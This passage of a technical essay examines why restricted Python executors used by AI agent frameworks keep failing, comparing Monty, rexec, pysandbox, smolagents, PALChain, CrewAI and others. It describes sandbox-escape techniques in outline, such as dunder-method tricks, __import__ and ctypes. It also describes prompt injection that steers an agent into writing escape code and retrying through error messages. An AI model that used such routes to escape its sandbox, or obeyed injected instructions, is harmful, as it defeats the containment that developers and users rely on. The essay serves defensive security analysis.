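Monty also keeps gaining features, and any of them could introduce another bug. CPython has memory bugs too, including the one that OSV records as letting code bypass RestrictedPython. An attacker has many other ways to escape an in-process filter, but memory bugs are the main way out of Monty for an attacker who has no useful host function to call.

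Willison had an AI coding agent review Monty in May. *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) reports that missing features and resources generally produced clean errors and did not let code into the host. The review is a useful outside check, but a single review by a coding agent is not a full security audit.

### What an escape from Monty would reach

Monty originally ran inside the host process, so an escape immediately gave the escaped code the host's powers. Prefect, whose FastMCP library uses Monty by default to run code for agents, gave this as its reason for helping fund the second bounty. Since the summer, Pydantic's Python package has run Monty in separate worker processes. If a program crashes the interpreter, the host loses only that worker and starts another.

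The workers also start with almost no environment variables, so code that escapes will not find the host's keys there. But escaped code could still read the application's files or open network connections, because a worker on the same machine has the application's operating-system permissions. By default, a worker may handle up to 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, so an attacker who takes over a worker could spy on later users. Pydantic advises developers whose users do not trust one another to lower this limit to one.

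### Host functions and resource limits

Monty cannot check whether the functions a developer supplies are safe, and they run on the host with its full authority. A function that reads any path it receives lets the model's code read every file the host can read, and one that fetches any address recreates the problem smolagents has with the `requests` library. Even two carefully written functions can be dangerous together. If one reads a customer's messages and another sends email, a prompt injection could make the model forward the messages without its code escaping Monty.

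Pydantic made such a mistake on its own bounty server. Someone wrote to a fake file at the secret's path, and other participants read it and thought they had won. Pydantic reported that the developer who built the file interface had misused it because its design was confusing. Monty now confines a program to the directories the host has shared with it, and in the third round Pydantic offered a bounty for any escape from them.

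Monty can stop an endless loop and block the creation of an enormous string before it takes up any memory. But the limits on time and memory are off unless the developer sets them. The time limits also restart with each new piece of code, so a host that keeps accepting programs has to track the total itself. After a program hits a limit, Monty's internal state may be corrupt, so Pydantic tells developers to discard the session. Monty doesn't do this automatically.

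Loading a saved Monty session carries a risk like that of loading a pickle file. Monty does not check who produced the data, so a forged file could change the resource limits or request calls to host functions. If outsiders can alter stored sessions, the host has to verify each one before loading it.

### Monty inside a container

Developers can combine the two approaches by running Monty in a container on a separate machine. An attacker who escapes Monty through a bug then reaches only a container with nothing valuable in it. Pydantic sells a server that works this way. In Pydantic's own test, starting a sandbox and running ten commands took about 7 ms, but both containers were on one machine, and a real network would add to this time. The combination keeps most of Monty's speed but loses much of its convenience, because the developer has to set up and run a container.

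## Why the same failure recurs

Monty closes most of the escape routes that attackers used in CPython. Many restricted executors built on CPython failed in similar ways, even though their developers worked separately and put their checks in different places. Five facts about CPython and its filters explain this similarity better than carelessness alone.

### From objects to escapes

Most filters check names and syntax, but code acts on the host through CPython's objects. The function that opens files works the same under any name and however the code obtained it. PALChain's AST check, for example, rejected import statements but accepted a direct call to `__import__`, which also imports modules. The smolagents executor compares the objects themselves, which is better, but only for the operations its developers thought to check.

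Ordinary operations in Python also call methods that the code never names. *Capabilities for Python?* (Van Rossum, 2009) describes a technique that Pedroni had devised years earlier to prove rexec unsafe. The untrusted code defines a class in which one dunder method is a powerful built-in, then passes an object of that class to the trusted supervisor. When the supervisor performs a routine operation on the object, such as a type conversion, Python calls the built-in with the supervisor's permissions. Players used this technique against Tav's safelite.py. Code later escaped from smolagents through `with` statements because a guard on explicit calls does not check implicit ones.

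Useful libraries bring ambient authority with them because they usually combine harmless and dangerous functions, and code that can import a library gets both. For instance, a smolagents agent with permission to use pandas and numpy could write files. In *Re: Capabilities*, a 2003 post to the Python developers' mailing list, Zooko distinguished between removing dangerous tools and separating them from the common ones. Removal is quicker, but Zooko thought it produced code that could do nothing useful or harmful.

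Users also object when a sandbox removes features they rely on. Van Rossum worked on App Engine, a Google hosting service where Python programs could not write to the file system, open network sockets or start threads. He thought these limits were very reasonable, but almost every one caused serious problems for some users. Developers of agent frameworks face similar pressure to allow one more library.

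Python keeps gaining features, and its developers do not design them around other people's filters. New-style classes, for example, widened the holes in rexec. In 2009 a commenter on van Rossum's post complained that Python 3.0 had made things significantly harder for CapPython, Mark Seaborn's experimental safe subset of Python. Van Rossum wrote in *CapPython's use of unbound methods* (2009) that people could have a different language that resembled Python, but they should not complain when Python 3 broke it. That seems fair, but it means a filter's maintainers must audit every release of a language they do not control.

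Finally, an attacker needs only one route that the defender failed to close. Stinner wrote of pysandbox that "a single bug is enough to escape the whole sandbox". Van Rossum's confidence in a supervisor fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose developers have a 98% chance of handling each operation correctly and make mistakes independently. A filter with 50 operations then has about a 36% chance of containing no mistake (0.98⁵⁰), and one with 200 operations has about a 2% chance. Real mistakes are not independent, and patches remove some of them, so these numbers are only illustrative. Van Rossum thought repeated patching might eventually make Tav's toy supervisor impenetrable, but he did not expect patching to do the same for a full-featured one within decades.

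The designs that have done better avoid at least one of these problems. An arithmetic-only parser has few operations to check, and Monty's objects give code no power over the host.

### "Why Not A Sandbox"

Steve Dower writes in the "Why Not A Sandbox" section of *PEP 578*, his 2018 proposal to add audit hooks to Python, that people have tried to sandbox CPython many times and "each past attempt has failed". The basic problem, he writes, is that a sandbox has to deny certain abilities to untrusted code while leaving them available to Python itself.

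Dower's example is the ability to compile text into bytecode. Removing it completely stops Python from importing modules from source code, but leaving any of it in place gives code too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower adds that there is not yet a feasible general way to tell whether an operation is safe.

The old manual for rexec describes a small version of this dilemma. Restricted code could shut down the interpreter by calling `sys.exit`. Removing that function was not enough, because the code could still raise `SystemExit` directly, and removing the exception would have broken library code that used it. The manual therefore advised hosts to catch `SystemExit` whenever they ran restricted code.

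Audit hooks mainly report what a program does. Dower, who proposed them, argued that detecting an intruder is significantly more important than early prevention, which tends to push attackers towards methods that are harder to detect. He acknowledged that a hook can also stop an operation, which allows some sandboxing. By 2021 a security contest had included a challenge based on this ability, and Python's security team received several reports of flaws as a result. Stinner (2021) attributed the reports to a misunderstanding, since the design explicitly excludes using the hooks to build a sandbox.

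RestrictedPython is a partial exception to Dower's verdict on past attempts. Programmers were using it in 2018 and still are, although its maintainers do not call it a sandbox.

### Code that can use only what it has been handed

In the object-capability model, code can use a resource only if it holds a reference to that resource, which it can get only from other code that already has one. *Securing Python*, a 2006 design document by the Python developer Brett Cannon, contrasts this with Unix file permissions. A Unix program runs with its user's permissions, so it can delete all of that user's files. Under the capability model, a host that wanted a program to price Olivia's bagels could give it an open price list but not the `open` function, and the program could damage only that file.

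If the model held in CPython, nobody would need to recognise dangerous code. Cannon listed three requirements: references that code cannot forge, private storage for objects, and no mutable state shared across the boundary. Python met only the first. Python code cannot turn a memory address into an object unless it can reach `ctypes`, a module that gives access to arbitrary memory and that CrewAI left off its deny list.

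Private storage matters because a host often needs to give code a limited stand-in for an object, as Bastion did. Ordinary Python code can take the real object out of the stand-in. A contributor to the developers' mailing list argued in *Security capabilities in Python* that a function's local variables could hide the real object, but Cannon noted that code can inspect those variables too. The contributor's approach also relied on the interpreter's restricted mode, which Python 3 lacks. Cannon planned to write the stand-ins in C, which would keep Python code from looking inside them.

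CPython also shares state widely. For example, the `__subclasses__` method returned classes that other interpreters in the same process had defined. Cannon was willing to remove such features from the language for security, but Eby (2006), in *new security doc using object-capabilities*, replied that Zope 3 had sandboxed code without changing Python. Cannon's plan marks the removal of `__subclasses__` as done, but CPython still has the method, and attackers still use it.

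Seaborn's CapPython checked each program before running it and rejected anything outside a safe subset of Python, much as Joe-E does for Java. It did not modify the interpreter. In *CapPython revisited* (2009), Seaborn conceded that van Rossum's criticisms were largely right and that a lot of existing Python code would fail the check, though he had never expected large amounts to pass.

Van Rossum doubted that a secure subset could attract enough users, because Python programmers depend on a large standard library and much of it would not work. This objection is weaker for agents. A language model writes a new program for each task, so compatibility with old code matters less, and the model can adapt to a smaller language. Monty comes close to the capability model but does not support third-party packages.

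### Four defences of the filter

Filters help prevent accidents, and safepyrun is presented as doing little more than that. But a model can still overwrite a file by mistake using a permitted library. If the agent reads untrusted text, that text may also lead it to write an attacker's program, even if its earlier programs were harmless, so the developer has to plan for attacks.

A maintained filter also makes attacks harder, since finding a new escape takes skill and time. Attacks become much easier once somebody publishes the method. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* notes that an exploit for the latest smolagents escape is already public. Nick Coghlan, a Python developer who replied to Stinner in 2013, trusted only platform-level isolation, such as Linux containers. He thought even Lua, which has a much smaller attack surface than Python, was hard to secure inside a process.

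The extra work a filter makes for an attacker is useful when the filter is one layer of several. App Engine had successively harder barriers between Python and C code, between the process and the operating system's kernel, and around the virtual machine. An attacker who got past Python's restrictions still had to get through the others. The local smolagents executor has no such layers behind it.

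The attacker must first steer the model, which can be difficult. PandasAI's long template, for example, defeated many simple attacks. But models do not resist reliably, and some of the public apps that Liu, Deng and colleagues attacked ran a command as soon as the researchers asked. Having to steer the model makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not limit the damage if the attack succeeds.

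Clear labels help the developers who read them. The README for pysandbox, for example, tells developers to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" But the history of rexec casts doubt on the last defence, that such a label is sufficient warning. Van Rossum approved a label for rexec, then disabled the module less than five months later.

Warnings can take months to reach developers. In May 2003, four months after van Rossum's announcement, Germano was still passing on the "bad news about rexec" to developers working on Python in Blender, a 3D graphics program (*Security and the rexec module*, 2003). A disabled module raises an error for everyone who tries to use it, including those who missed the news, whereas a warning label may never reach people who install the executor as part of another package.

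Developers who follow a label's advice may also need guidance it doesn't contain. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2025 flaw in the recommended alternative, the remote executor, that let an attacker run code by sending crafted pickle data. Snyk lists no fixed version, although Hugging Face now turns pickle off by default.

### How the agent cases differ from rexec

The rexec module was meant to contain applets that the host knew came from strangers. In an agent, the code comes from a model that the developer chose and probably trusts, but the model may have read a stranger's instructions on a web page, so an attacker doesn't need direct access to the executor. This makes the threat easy to underestimate, as Hugging Face did in an early version of its security guide.

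A model can also try again after an error. An applet's code was fixed, so it failed if rexec blocked it. An agent framework normally sends the error back to the model, which writes a new program. This helps with legitimate tasks, but a model under an attacker's influence can use the same messages to search for an escape. In smolagents, the error for a forbidden import lists the modules that the code may use. None of the studies of these frameworks measured how often a manipulated model finds an escape by retrying.

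Python's developers disabled rexec, while most of the agent frameworks kept their executors and either relabeled them or added a setting. The table compares the main cases and includes Monty for contrast. A dash marks missing information.

| Executor | Where the filter acted | What it missed | Fix | What the maintainers now promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rexec and Bastion | Names available to the code, and attributes hidden by the interpreter | Deletion of the built-ins entry; new-style classes | A patch for the entry, then both modules disabled | Nothing; Python 3 has neither module |
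| pysandbox | Built-ins and object attributes | Changes to the built-ins; error reports and tracebacks | More functions and attributes blocked | Nothing; "broken by design" |
| RestrictedPython | Rewritten code, with guards at run time | String formatting, stack frames and newer language features | A new release for each flaw | Continued maintenance, but not a sandbox |
| LLMMathChain | Nothing at first, then the names passed to numexpr | Any Python in the text, which numexpr passed to eval | A text filter inside numexpr | Removal in LangChain 2.0.0 |
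| LLMSymbolicMathChain | Nothing | Any Python in the text, which SymPy passed to eval | A required setting with a supposedly safe mode | Only predefined operations in that mode, which the code does not ensure |
| PALChain | The AST, before the program ran | `__import__`, then dunder attributes | Longer deny lists, then an opt-in | Nothing; unsuitable for production |
| smolagents | Each operation and the value it returned | Calls inside expressions; dunder methods | Wrapped functions and a ban on most dunder methods; none listed for the 2026 escape | Restricted access, but "not a security sandbox" |
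| LlamaIndex | Nothing at first, then `safe_eval` | A route through a third-party library | — | — |
| PandasAI | Keywords and functions in the code | References between objects | — | — |
| CrewAI's SandboxPython | A deny list of modules | `ctypes` | Removal of the whole tool | Nothing; use an external sandbox |
| n8n | Pyodide, then a runner with its own restrictions | Access to Node.js; string formatting, exceptions and built-in objects | A new runner, then a patch for each flaw | — |
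| Monty | No filter; the interpreter lacks operations on the host | A list that the garbage collector released too early | A change to the garbage collector | Ready for production |

Van Rossum disabled rexec even though its users had no ready replacement. Agent developers can already choose a container, a hosted service or Monty, so losing a weak local executor would hurt them less than losing rexec hurt PL/Python users. But a local executor is convenient for newcomers, which gives a framework's maintainers a reason to keep it. CrewAI removed its executor despite that convenience.
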